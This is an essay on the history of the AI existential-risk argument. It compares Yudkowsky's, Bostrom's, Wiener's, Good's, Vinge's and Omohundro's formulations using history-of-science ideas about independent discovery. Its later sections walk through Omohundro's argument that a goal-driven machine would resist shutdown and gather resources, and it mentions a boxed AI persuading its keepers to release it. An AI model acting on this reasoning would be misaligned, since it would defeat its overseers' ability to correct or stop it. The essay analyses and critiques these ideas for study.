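# Independent Formulations of the AI Risk Argument, and What Their Convergence Shows

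## The founding organisations, the argument they made, and the question of credit

The AI risk argument holds that people may build machines far more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and suffer a catastrophe as a result, perhaps extinction. Most accounts trace organised work on that danger to two small founding organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others started the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit, in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005.

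Other people made similar arguments partly outside those groups. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed machines will tend to protect themselves unless their designers prevent it. Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains, predicted a war over whether to create machines vastly more intelligent than humans. Several academic AI researchers also gave warnings. If these people thought of the problem independently, perhaps the founding organisations matter less than they do in the usual story, and someone would have noticed the danger once computers became good enough.

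A history of the AI risk argument has to explain how people came to state the argument, how it gained recognition, and how people built a field around it, with salaries, conferences and research programmes. Recognition means that a substantial part of a field or a government accepts the problem as real and worth working on, and it can come decades after someone states the argument. The three events may have different causes, and a person who deserves credit for one may deserve none for the others.

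### Two groups and one conversation

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The organisation, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than humans. Between 2000 and 2003, by MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem.

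The Oxford institute had a wider brief. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes its mission as studying humanity's big-picture questions, including its worst dangers. It was part of the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024, as 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* reported. Sandberg (2024) wrote an insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. The same caution applies to MIRI's account of itself, including its statement that it was "among the first" to see artificial superintelligence as the most important event of the century.

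Each group has an early text that sets out the argument. The Singularity Institute published the near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) in June 2001. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a short conference paper, came out two years before Bostrom's institute existed.

These should not be counted as two separate discoveries, because Bostrom cites *Creating Friendly AI* where he says that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. Both men had also used the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, reports that hundreds of discussions on the list contained ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Lukeprog is Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when he wrote the timeline. Subscribers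 had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so it is hard to say who on the list thought of what first.

### The argument in five premises

The argument in these texts comes apart into five premises:

1. Machines can come to exceed human ability by a wide margin.
2. The goals of such machines need not match human goals.
3. Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and to avoid being stopped.
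4. Humans could then lose control.
5. The outcome could be catastrophic.

The argument needs premise 3 because a machine with odd goals could otherwise be harmless. It might pursue them without affecting anyone, or let somebody switch it off. Premise 3 explains why the machine would compete with people for matter and energy and resist correction, whatever its goals were. An author who leaves it out has to explain the disaster some other way, such as by an accident that happens too fast for anyone to stop, or by machines with human-like ambitions.

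Both authors relied on self-improvement to support premise 1. Yudkowsky expected a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite itself, to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours. He recommended planning for this case on engineering grounds, just as the designer of a toll bridge should assume heavier traffic than the accountant does. He also thought it was the most likely case. Bostrom wrote that the last stage might take "days rather than years".

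A large part of *Creating Friendly AI* concerns premise 2. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, so a machine would have no natural tendency to resent its makers or rebel against them. By the same reasoning, it would have no natural kindness either. Bostrom illustrated the point with an example that became famous, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nine years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

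Yudkowsky had already argued for premise 3 in 2001, under the heading "Convergent Subgoals". He reasoned that a system is more likely to achieve a typical goal if an effective agent is pursuing it in the future. The system's own survival is a simple way to ensure that such an agent exists, and gaining power is a simple way to make it effective. On this view survival has no value in itself, since an agent with the same goals newly arrived from another star would serve just as well. He listed exceptions, including a machine whose goal is to end itself and one that can achieve its goal once and for all, which has no reason to exist afterwards. But he argued that for any goal that more computing power helps to fulfil, even slightly, turning the whole solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware is a convergent subgoal.

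Still, he wrote that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". A subgoal matters only as a means to its parent goal, so a machine that really had friendly goals would not pursue power at people's expense. He feared a mistake in the goals themselves. His example is a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and which consumes the solar system and its inhabitants in the attempt. He thought only reckless stupidity could lead a programmer to build such a machine.

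Bostrom's 2003 paper contains part of premise 3. He argued that an agent whose top goal is X will not choose to become an agent that wants Y, because X would then be less likely to come about. He used this mainly to reassure readers that a machine that starts friendly will stay friendly. The paperclip machine in the paper resists any change to its goal for the same reason. It also turns the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories, but this is only an example, and the paper does not claim that most goals would lead a machine to seek resources. Bostrom made that general claim in his 2012 paper, as the "instrumental convergence thesis", with a footnote to Omohundro's "two pioneering papers" on the subject.

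The two texts make similar claims about loss of control (premise 4). Yudkowsky assumed that people cannot forcibly constrain an advanced AI and that the first version must reach superhuman ability without a single irrecoverable error. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rival and could thwart any attempt to interfere with it. He argued that even one running on an isolated computer and communicating only by text might persuade its keepers to let it out, and he cited an informal experiment by Yudkowsky as evidence.

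Both extended premise 5 to the whole human future, but neither concluded that people should refrain from building such machines. Bostrom judged that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers, advanced nanotechnology above all. *Creating Friendly AI* has a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment in the list of policies in its table of contents. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem. People who share all five premises can therefore still disagree about what to do, and an organisation can change its policy while keeping the argument.

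### What was already in print

Three earlier texts matter because almost anyone who wrote about AI risk after 1993 could have read them. Each is a possible common source, meaning a text that two later authors both drew on, so their agreement does not count as two separate discoveries.

The oldest is by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can only do what people have put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, beat the man who had programmed it. His argument was mainly about speed. A machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the harm is done, as a driver may see a wall too late to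 brake. In that case, he wrote, people need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they want. He imagined a learning machine, trained on war games and put in charge of nuclear weapons, that wins on points under the rules of the game but fails to keep the nation alive.

That covers premises 2, 4 and 5, and a present-day reader would recognise its version of premise 2 at once. Wiener had premise 1 only in part. He refused to set a limit to what machines might do, but he expected the brain to remain better at some level "for a long time at least", and he stressed that a machine can be dangerous without being more intelligent than a person. He did not have premise 3, because his machines do not resist anyone and the danger is that people fail to reach the switch in time. He named a predecessor, the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted that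 machines would take control of mankind.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied premise 1 in the form that later authors nearly always quote. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to his note on the paper's origins, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he had given talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963. This passage touches on premises 2 and 4 only in the proviso about docility. Contrary to premise 5, Good opens the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends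 on building the machine early.

Good's other papers are darker, and a later author might have read those instead. In 1959, in a passage lukeprog quotes, he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or "to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one. This is close to premise 3, but he treated selfishness as a trait a machine might happen to have, whereas under the premise almost any goal leads to self-protection. In a 1970 paper, also quoted by lukeprog, he described a machine that avoids being switched off by choosing its own operators and later replacing them with robots.

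The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote *Technological Singularity* for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and runaway change beyond any hope of control. He argued that confinement would fail, just as a person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. He also argued that strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. He thought human extinction was possible and that there might be worse outcomes.

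This states premises 1, 4 and 5 forcefully. On premise 2, Vinge said that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits, which implies that it would have its own goals but does little to explain where they come from. Premise 3 is missing. The prisoner in the locked house wants to get out because he is human, so the analogy shows how a machine could escape but assumes that it would want to.

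| Premise | Wiener, 1960 | Good, 1965 (the "explosion" passage) | Vinge, 1993 | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Bostrom, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Far beyond human ability | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Goals need not match ours | yes | hinted | partly | yes | yes |
| 3. Most goals favour resources and self-protection | no | no | no | yes | partly |
| 4. Loss of control | yes | as a proviso | yes | yes | yes |
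| 5. Catastrophe | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

By 1993, a reader with access to a good library could thus have found four of the five premises, though not all in one place. The founders acknowledged their sources. Bostrom cites Vinge for the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute's case for its own work by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's 1965 proposal. An outsider who agrees with them on premises 1, 4 and 5 may simply have read the same few pages. Agreement on premise 3, stated as a general claim about goals, is harder to explain this way but still possible, since lukeprog finds a machine with self-preservation and gathering resources as subgoals in Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*.

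### From repetition to credit

One reader of the timeline doubted that it had been worth the time to write. Lukeprog answered that such a history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people to predict how often others come to conclusions about AI risk independently. There is an inference behind that answer, and it has four steps:

(a) Several outsiders made the same argument as the founding organisations.

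(b) They did so independently.

(c) Shared conditions are the best explanation of independent repetition.

(d) Those conditions, more than promotion, produced recognition.

"Conditions" here means developments that no single promoter controls and that make an argument easier to think of or to believe, such as cheaper computing or machines that can recognise what is in a picture. The inference has an attractive model in the history of science. The sociologist Robert Merton collected cases of two or more people making the same discovery independently, which he called multiples. When several people make the same discovery, no one of them looks indispensable to it.

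The steps need different kinds of evidence. Step (a) depends on how much two arguments must share before they count as the same. De Garis's war and Bostrom's paperclips both end in catastrophe, but they may have little else in common. Step (b) needs biographical evidence of what an author had read and whom he had met by a certain date. Step (c) needs evidence that its explanation is more plausible than its rivals, the most obvious of which is a common source. Step (d) moves from the statement of an argument to its acceptance, and evidence about who thought of it first does not by itself show why other people came to believe it.

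The rival explanation that step (d) has to outweigh is the work of an entrepreneur. In research on agenda-setting, which examines why governments and professions take up some problems and neglect others, an entrepreneur is a person or group that spends time, money and reputation on getting others to take up a problem. An entrepreneur need not seek profit, and can promote an argument that somebody else stated first.

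Good's 1970 paper shows that the argument can be stated decades before an organisation promotes it. Good wrote that "an association for considering it should be started", and he hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards. By MIRI's account, the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem was the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000.

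## What counts as an independent formulation of the same argument

Steps (a) and (b) of the inference are that several outsiders made the same argument as the founding organisations, and that they did so independently. How many authors qualify depends on how strictly one reads "same" and "independently". Sociologists and historians of science have argued over both words for about a century, because different scientists quite often make the same discovery.

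### Multiples and singletons

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a paper whose title asked whether inventions are inevitable. Clancy recounts in *How common is independent discovery?* that they had compiled nearly 150 examples of independent discovery. A familiar case is the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications at almost the same time. People draw up such lists to show that once existing knowledge comes close to an invention, several inventors are likely to reach it. Clancy objects that a list shows only that this can happen. We have to measure the rate of independent discovery to learn how often it does.

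Merton turned the idea into a general claim. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, quotes a 1961 paper in which he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries that only one person has made, which he called singletons, need a special explanation, usually that somebody published first and everyone else stopped. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes such singletons as forestalled multiples. He reports that one of Merton's reasons for believing in them was that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which would make little sense if they did not expect rivals to make the same discovery soon. Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again.

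The claim is hard to test because once someone publishes a discovery, others no longer have a reason to finish the same work. A historian can therefore say of almost any discovery made by one person that others would have made it independently, given more time.

Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) also counts discoveries made years apart, provided that the later scientist did not know of the earlier one. By that rule, an author writing in 2008 could still have independently discovered something that Yudkowsky published in 2001. But the longer the gap, the more chances the idea has had to reach the later author. Merton's own subject is an example. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein all noticed, at different times, that discoveries come in multiples, and they drew roughly the same lesson. Merton complained that people had repeated the idea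 for at least a century and a half without developing it into a field of study.

He was also careful to call a discovery only nearly inevitable, and only when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. But nobody had worked out how many investigators are enough. Historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed. Scientists also often overlook a published result and take it up only after others have found it again. Repetition can therefore help an idea gain acceptance, even though later discoverers add nothing to its content.

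### Twelve pioneers and one principle

The discovery of energy conservation is a good test case for deciding when two formulations are the same. The principle holds that energy can change form but its total amount stays constant. In 1959 Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, treated it as a simultaneous discovery. *Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir 2019) summarises his case and the replies to it. Kuhn found twelve people who each grasped essential parts of the principle, but he called them "pioneers" rather than discoverers because their ideas differed so much. Four of them, Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann Helmholtz, combined a general statement with quantitative applications. Another four, including the French engineer Sadi Carnot, dealt only with the exchange of heat and work. The remaining four, including Michael Faraday, had no quantitative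 concept of energy.

Yehuda Elkana objected in 1970 that the people credited with discovering energy conservation had worked on different problems and reached different results. An English group studied how efficiently one mechanical power converts into another, and eventually showed that heat is a kind of motion. A mostly German group studied where animals get their heat and whether nature conserves anything, and Helmholtz developed this work into a mathematical law.

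Carnot and Colding show how much the objection matters. Bowler and Morus (2020) explain in *The Conservation of Energy* that Carnot, in his 1824 book, held that a steam engine produces work by moving heat from a hot body to a cold one, without using up any of the heat. That contradicts the principle Kuhn credits him with helping to discover. His unpublished manuscripts indicate that he later changed his mind, so his place on the list depends on whether private notes count.

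*Conservation and controversy* (Kragh, 2009) reports that the Danish engineer Colding started from a religious belief that the forces of nature express God's essence and so cannot perish. He then measured the heat that friction produces and reported in 1843 that it is strictly proportional to the work spent. This resembles Joule's result, but in 1856 Colding argued that thinking also draws on these forces, and concluded that their total must be falling as intellectual life grows. Listing him as a discoverer of energy conservation means leaving out this conclusion. Kragh remarks that even Mayer's and Joule's discoveries count as "the same thing" only in hindsight.

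The number of discoverers therefore depends on how one describes the discovery. If grasping some essential part of it is enough, Kuhn's list has twelve people, and *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, lists twenty. If the discovery is a general quantitative law, there are four. Katzir reports that the historian Kenneth Caneva found neither a concept of energy nor its conservation in the work of Colding, one of the four, which would leave three.

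Whether two writers made the same argument about AI risk depends on how the argument is described. If the argument is that "machines may one day take control", even Samuel Butler made it. If it must include premise 3 as a general claim about goals, neither Wiener nor Vinge did. The right description depends on what one is trying to explain. Cheaper computing might explain why many people began to worry about machines, but not why two of them reasoned in the same way about what a machine with an arbitrary goal would do.

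Kuhn's list also did not settle which conditions had produced it. He named three: a growing number of known processes that convert one force into another, a concern with engines, and a belief in a single indestructible force, which he associated with a German school of romantic philosophy. According to Katzir, later historians rejected two of them. Physicists had known of many conversion processes since the late eighteenth century, and closer study found no link between any important contributor and the German school. Historians still accepted the concern with engines, though it did not influence Helmholtz. Another critic, Crosbie Smith, thought that the first statements of the principle mattered less than its reception. He gave much of the credit to the British physicist William Thomson and his circle, who built a new way of doing physics on the principle.

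Two writers can also express the same idea in different words. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca spent decades accusing Vilfredo Pareto of taking his theory of "the political class" and renaming it the "elite". In a passage Merton quotes, Mosca complained that in the social sciences one can always repeat a concept by changing the words. Yudkowsky's "convergent subgoals" and Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" are two names for much the same claim, so a comparison has to go premise by premise.

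### Why a warning is not a discovery

The mathematicians John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier usually share the credit for discovering Neptune. If they had both been wrong, a telescope would have shown it. Merton could therefore say that when several people make a discovery independently, this helps to confirm it, although he added that people have sometimes arrived at errors independently. No such check exists for a warning about machines that nobody has yet built. Several people may give the warning because it is true, or because films they have all seen suggested it to them.

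Bowler and Morus ask whether the conservation of energy is something people can discover, like a planet, since it is a generalisation and some of its "discoverers" doubted that it existed outside their theories. The AI risk argument is even less like a planet, so "formulation" is a safer word for it than "discovery".

People can also share a fear without sharing the reasoning behind it. Wiener and Vinge both feared a loss of control, but Wiener's machine pursues a badly chosen purpose too fast for anyone to correct it, while Vinge's tries to escape. These dangers have different remedies, but a count of people who warned of "loss of control" would group them together.

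One way to tell such arguments apart is to remove a premise and check whether the warning still holds. Suppose most goals gave a machine no reason to gather resources or avoid being stopped. Wiener's warning would still hold, because it doesn't assume otherwise, but Yudkowsky could no longer explain why a machine built to solve a mathematical problem would consume the solar system.

A formulation also needs premises that a reader can identify, and some account of how they lead to the conclusion. A passing remark that machines might end up in charge does not meet this standard. Its author is in much the same position as William Crookes, who noticed that photographic plates fogged near the vacuum tube he had invented, and sent equipment back to the manufacturer as defective. Crookes was one of several people who came across X-rays before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, according to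 *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999). Two men in Pennsylvania had made pictures like Röntgen's six years before he did and filed them away.

### Darwin, Wallace and Malthus

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the theory of natural selection. Darwin had developed his version years before Wallace's reached him. Ione writes that Darwin was struck by the coincidence because Wallace's terms matched his own chapter headings. The Linnean Society heard their work together on 1 July 1858.

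On the usual account, neither Charles Darwin nor Alfred Russel Wallace took the theory of natural selection from the other. But both had read Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population tends to outgrow the supply of food, and both later credited him with prompting the theory. People were also already discussing evolution. This looks like a common source, and one might conclude that there was only one discovery, already implicit in Malthus's work.

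Two authors who share a source can still reach parts of an argument independently, so it is better to judge independence premise by premise and to concentrate on the decisive premises, without which an author's conclusion does not follow. Darwin and Wallace both took the pressure on resources from Malthus, but he did not argue that this pressure turns one species into another. Each of them added that step. Their shared reading explains why they agreed about scarcity, but not why they agreed about its effect on species. In the same way, two authors who both took the intelligence explosion from Good may each have worked out for themselves what goals a machine would have.

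### Five grades of independence

An author's relation to an earlier formulation falls into one of five grades, and the grade may differ from premise to premise.

1. Full independence: no contact with the other author and no common source for the premise.
2. Common source: no contact, but both authors took the premise, or the main hint of it, from the same earlier text.
3. Late contact: the author had already formed the idea before meeting the other version.
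4. Contact in drafting: the author met the other version while writing the idea up.
5. Derivation: the author took the premise from the other formulation.

Full independence requires a dated text and some reason to think its author could not have known of the other formulation. Colding nearly meets this standard. He submitted his 1843 paper to the Royal Danish Academy without knowing of Mayer's or Joule's work, and the Academy did not publish it until 1856. As late as the 1860s, he remarked that Copenhagen's libraries did not hold the *Philosophical Magazine*, a leading British journal.

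But people who live far apart can still exchange ideas through letters and conversation. *Kuhn Revisited* reports that virtually everyone in its enlarged group either had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, and that Mayer's early papers were much more widely known than historians had recognised. Separate publications in separate countries are therefore weak evidence of independence, although a person may have read Mayer after forming the idea. The private Extropians mailing list presents the same difficulty for AI risk, because someone could have met the argument there and left no trace of it.

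The usual evidence for a common source is that two authors cite or recall the same text. This can mislead, because authors may cite a respectable predecessor who had little influence on them, and almost any two authors in a field will share a text that nearly everyone in it has read. It helps to ask how much of the argument the source already contained.

The typical evidence for late contact is an early draft followed by a later citation. A reader who has only the later text will easily mistake the case for derivation. Colding's 1850 papers mention Mayer and Joule in footnotes, and without his 1843 paper one might suppose that he had learned the idea from them. Early drafts can also mislead, because people read the finished theory back into them. Colding did not calculate how much work corresponds to a given amount of heat until 1847, so the 1843 paper establishes an early date for only part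 of what his later papers contain.

If two authors were in contact while one was drafting, independence depends on what changed in the draft after they met. Letters, acknowledgements and workshop attendance lists can establish that two people had met by a certain date, but they seldom record who told whom what. Of the people an author thanks for comments, one may have supplied a premise and another may have only corrected a spelling mistake. If a version from before the meeting exists, the author can claim independence for whatever is already in it.

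Citations, borrowed examples and borrowed wording are the usual signs that one formulation derives from another. A missing citation is only weak evidence of independence, because the author may have concealed the source, as Mosca believed Pareto had, thought the idea too well known to need a reference, or forgotten where it came from.

### What authors remember

Historians often have to rely on what authors say about themselves, but authors in a priority dispute have a claim to defend, so their accounts call for caution. When Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled over the invention of calculus, the Royal Society, of which Newton was president, appointed a committee to decide between them. Newton packed the committee and wrote much of its findings, including an anonymous remark, which Ione quotes, that "no one is a proper witness in his own cause". Merton and Elinor Barber examined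 264 multiples and found that 92 per cent of those before 1700 led to strenuous conflicts over priority. For the first half of the twentieth century the figure was 33 per cent, still a large share.

People who sincerely believe they thought of an idea independently can also be wrong. Merton discusses cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea. The statistician W. Allen Wallis and a co-author numbered the tables in their 1956 textbook by page, and believed they had thought of this themselves. An economist wrote to tell them that a 1932 handbook had used the same system. Wallis replied that he was virtually certain he had the book in his office, and that he might have looked at it once, noticed the numbering and forgotten it. The physiologist Otto Loewi forgot an idea of his own. He woke one night with what he thought was a new insight into how nerves transmit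 impulses, and proved it by experiment. Some years later, a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea eighteen years before that night.

An author's statement that an idea came from somebody else can be unreliable, even though it goes against the author's interest. Sigmund Freud told an American audience in 1909 that the credit for creating psychoanalysis belonged to his older colleague Josef Breuer. Five years later he wrote that friends thought he had been too generous, and concluded that he himself must have originated whatever was characteristic of it. An author on AI risk may also have reasons to give a friend or an employer too much credit, or to say little about ideas that came from a small non-profit with no academic standing. Statements made around the time the argument was formulated, before there was any credit to share, deserve the most weight.

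### A checklist for each author

1. What is the earliest dated text in which the author states the argument, and what does that version contain?
2. Which of the five premises does it include, in whatever words, and which has a later reader supplied?
3. How does the author get from capable machines to catastrophe, and would the warning survive without premise 3?
4. What had the author read, and whom had the author met, by that date?
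5. Which grade of independence fits each decisive premise? Where the evidence does not settle it, the answer is "unknown", not "independent".
6. Does the answer rest on documents from the time or on later recollection, and what did the witness stand to gain?

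## Omohundro's basic AI drives

Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced machine with a goal will protect itself and try to gain resources. This is premise 3 stated as a general claim, and Yudkowsky had already made that claim in 2001. If Omohundro arrived at it without Yudkowsky's help, he is the best example of an outsider who made the same argument as the founding organisations.

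His best-known text is the conference paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He used "drives" to mean tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He had already presented most of the argument in three talks in the autumn of 2007, and their transcripts show how he reasoned.

### From faulty software to economics

In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) began with software errors rather than dangerous machines, and concluded from them that people should not write software. A conversion error had destroyed a $500 million rocket, and a faulty program had given 28 cancer patients too much radiation, which killed eight of them. He had also helped develop a programming language containing a snippet of about thirty lines, which fifteen researchers and graduate students examined over six months before anyone found the error in it.

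His alternative was a program that writes programs. A user would specify the task, the hardware and the kinds of problem likely to come up, and the system would produce code that was provably correct and as fast as possible. The system has to make many choices without full information, such as which algorithm to run on data it has not yet seen. Omohundro took his theory of how to make these choices from economics, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had worked out in 1944 how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. He then described a "self-improving system", which has formal models of its own program, logic and hardware and can change every part of itself. Nobody had built one, but he knew of at least five groups that were trying, including his own company, Self-Aware Systems.

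Omohundro was by then an experienced AI researcher. In *Next Big Future Interview* (2011), he recalled taking a PhD in physics, writing machine-vision software at the company Thinking Machines, and building systems at the University of Illinois that read lips and learned grammars. He had taken classes with John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", on proving programs correct.

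### Why a machine would make itself rational

The argument begins with a machine that picks whichever action best serves its goal. Some of its options are changes to itself. A better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards, so Omohundro thought any sufficiently capable machine of this kind would try to improve itself, even if nobody had designed it to.

Omohundro's usual example was a robot that plays chess. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot plays ten games a day, wins eight of them and will run for ten years. It would win 29,200 games. If it spends a week rewriting its code and then wins 8.1 games a day, it gives up 56 wins that week and gains about 364 over the rest of the ten years.

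Phrases such as "look forward to" are shorthand. Salib (2026) notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that readers can take such language as metaphor without weakening the arguments, because an AI that pursues an objective through complex plans will act as if it had beliefs and goals.

Salib disputes the claim about self-improvement, and Omohundro's own reasoning gives some grounds to doubt it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) acknowledged that a rewrite might subtly change the machine's goals, so that it might behave badly for the rest of its existence by the standards it held before the rewrite. In the chess example, the week of rewriting is not worthwhile if it carries more than about a 1 per cent risk of producing a robot that no longer plays chess.

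Omohundro expected machines to deal with this risk by studying their own workings closely and stating their goals clearly before modifying themselves. But a machine would have to predict what a more capable successor would do, which is the problem its human designers already face. A machine that could not solve this problem might rationally choose not to modify itself.

A machine that can rewrite itself can also correct its own mistakes. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, from the Singularity Institute's September 2007 summit, concentrates on what he called vulnerabilities. A vulnerability uses up resources without bringing the machine anything it values. These resources are space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work.

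Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person drives from Palo Alto to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, and sees each leg of the trip as an improvement. If a loop takes three hours and costs $15, the driver loses that time and money on every loop and ends up back in Palo Alto.

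No set of scores can describe such preferences. San Francisco would have to score higher than Palo Alto, Berkeley higher than San Francisco, and Palo Alto higher than Berkeley, which would mean that Palo Alto scored higher than itself.

Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose a gambler thinks a horse has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of losing. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the horse wins, and another 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it loses. He has then paid $1.20 for a guaranteed $1. Economists call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

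The expected utility theorem connects these cases. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved it for gambles with known odds, and later economists extended it to cases such as horse races, where people have to judge the odds for themselves. In Omohundro's version, an agent without vulnerabilities must act as if it had a utility function, a rule that gives every possible future a number, and always chose the action with the highest expected utility:

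EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* is a possible outcome. P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to that outcome if it takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The agent multiplies the two for each outcome and adds up the results.

The economists started from axioms that a rational person ought to accept. Omohundro saw that a machine with a complicated history might not obey them, so he restated the theorem in terms of losses. A machine that breaks the axioms suffers losses, which give it a reason to change.

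Omohundro thought self-improvement would make machines more rational than animals or people. When he was younger, a bird attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car every day for a month. Evolution removes such a weakness only if the situation comes up often enough to affect breeding. A self-improving machine could look for its own weaknesses, including those that nothing had yet exploited.

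### Whether real machines would follow the theorem

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Omohundro's prediction as one of five in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. As *AI prediction case study 5* presents their objection, the theorem shows that an agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited, but it does not directly follow that an actual AI will turn itself into an expected utility maximiser.

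Bostrom made a similar point in 2012. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. The driver in Omohundro's example has a strong reason to stop driving in circles but much less reason to work out consistent preferences about cities he will never visit.

Omohundro had partial answers. In a talk on 4 November 2007, he argued that storing preferences as a utility function requires few of a machine's resources and rules out circular preferences. He accepted that no machine with limited computing power could be fully rational. In the 2011 interview, he described the drives as "very gross" tendencies that should appear "even in very sub-optimal designs".

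The 2011 answer is stronger because self-protection does not depend on the whole expected utility theorem. For example, the driver who goes in circles still needs a working car. A machine has a reason to keep running if its goal extends into the future and it can foresee that it will achieve less once somebody switches it off. Bostrom derived self-preservation this way, without using the theorem.

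The theorem matters more for how far a machine would go to achieve its goal. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. A true maximiser might make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck its count, because each check makes success slightly more certain and it has no other goal. A machine that stops when the result is good enough would not do this. If real systems are more like that, they may still have Omohundro's drives, but in a much milder form.

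The case study also identifies a hidden assumption in Omohundro's argument. Many humans do not seem bent on acquiring everything they can, so the argument must assume either that most superintelligent machines would have different motives from those people, or that the same people would develop the drives if they were made superintelligent. The case study calls this assumption potentially plausible but finds no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper. That evidence matters because humans, whose motives vary, are the only highly intelligent agents observed so far.

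### The chess robot and its off switch

Suppose the chess robot's operator is about to switch it off for good. If the robot allows this, it wins no more games, and its expected utility is 0. If it resists with a 5 per cent chance of success, its expected utility is 0.05 × 29,200, or 1,460 wins. Resisting would still be the better choice with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, even though nobody has given the robot a wish to live. Omohundro told his audience that a programmer may set out to write only a chess player and then find "the damn thing" resisting shutdown.

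The calculation depends on what the robot believes will happen next. If the operator wants to switch it off for a week, and the robot expects to win nine games a day afterwards instead of eight, then allowing the shutdown leads to 32,787 expected wins and resisting leads to at most 29,200, so the same goal now favours shutdown. Omohundro's self-preservation drive is therefore a tendency to preserve whatever helps with the goal, which is usually but not always the machine itself.

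Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) raises the more basic objection that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. A chess program searches board positions. "Somebody pulls the plug" is not a board position, so it cannot enter the calculation, whatever numbers one assigns to it.

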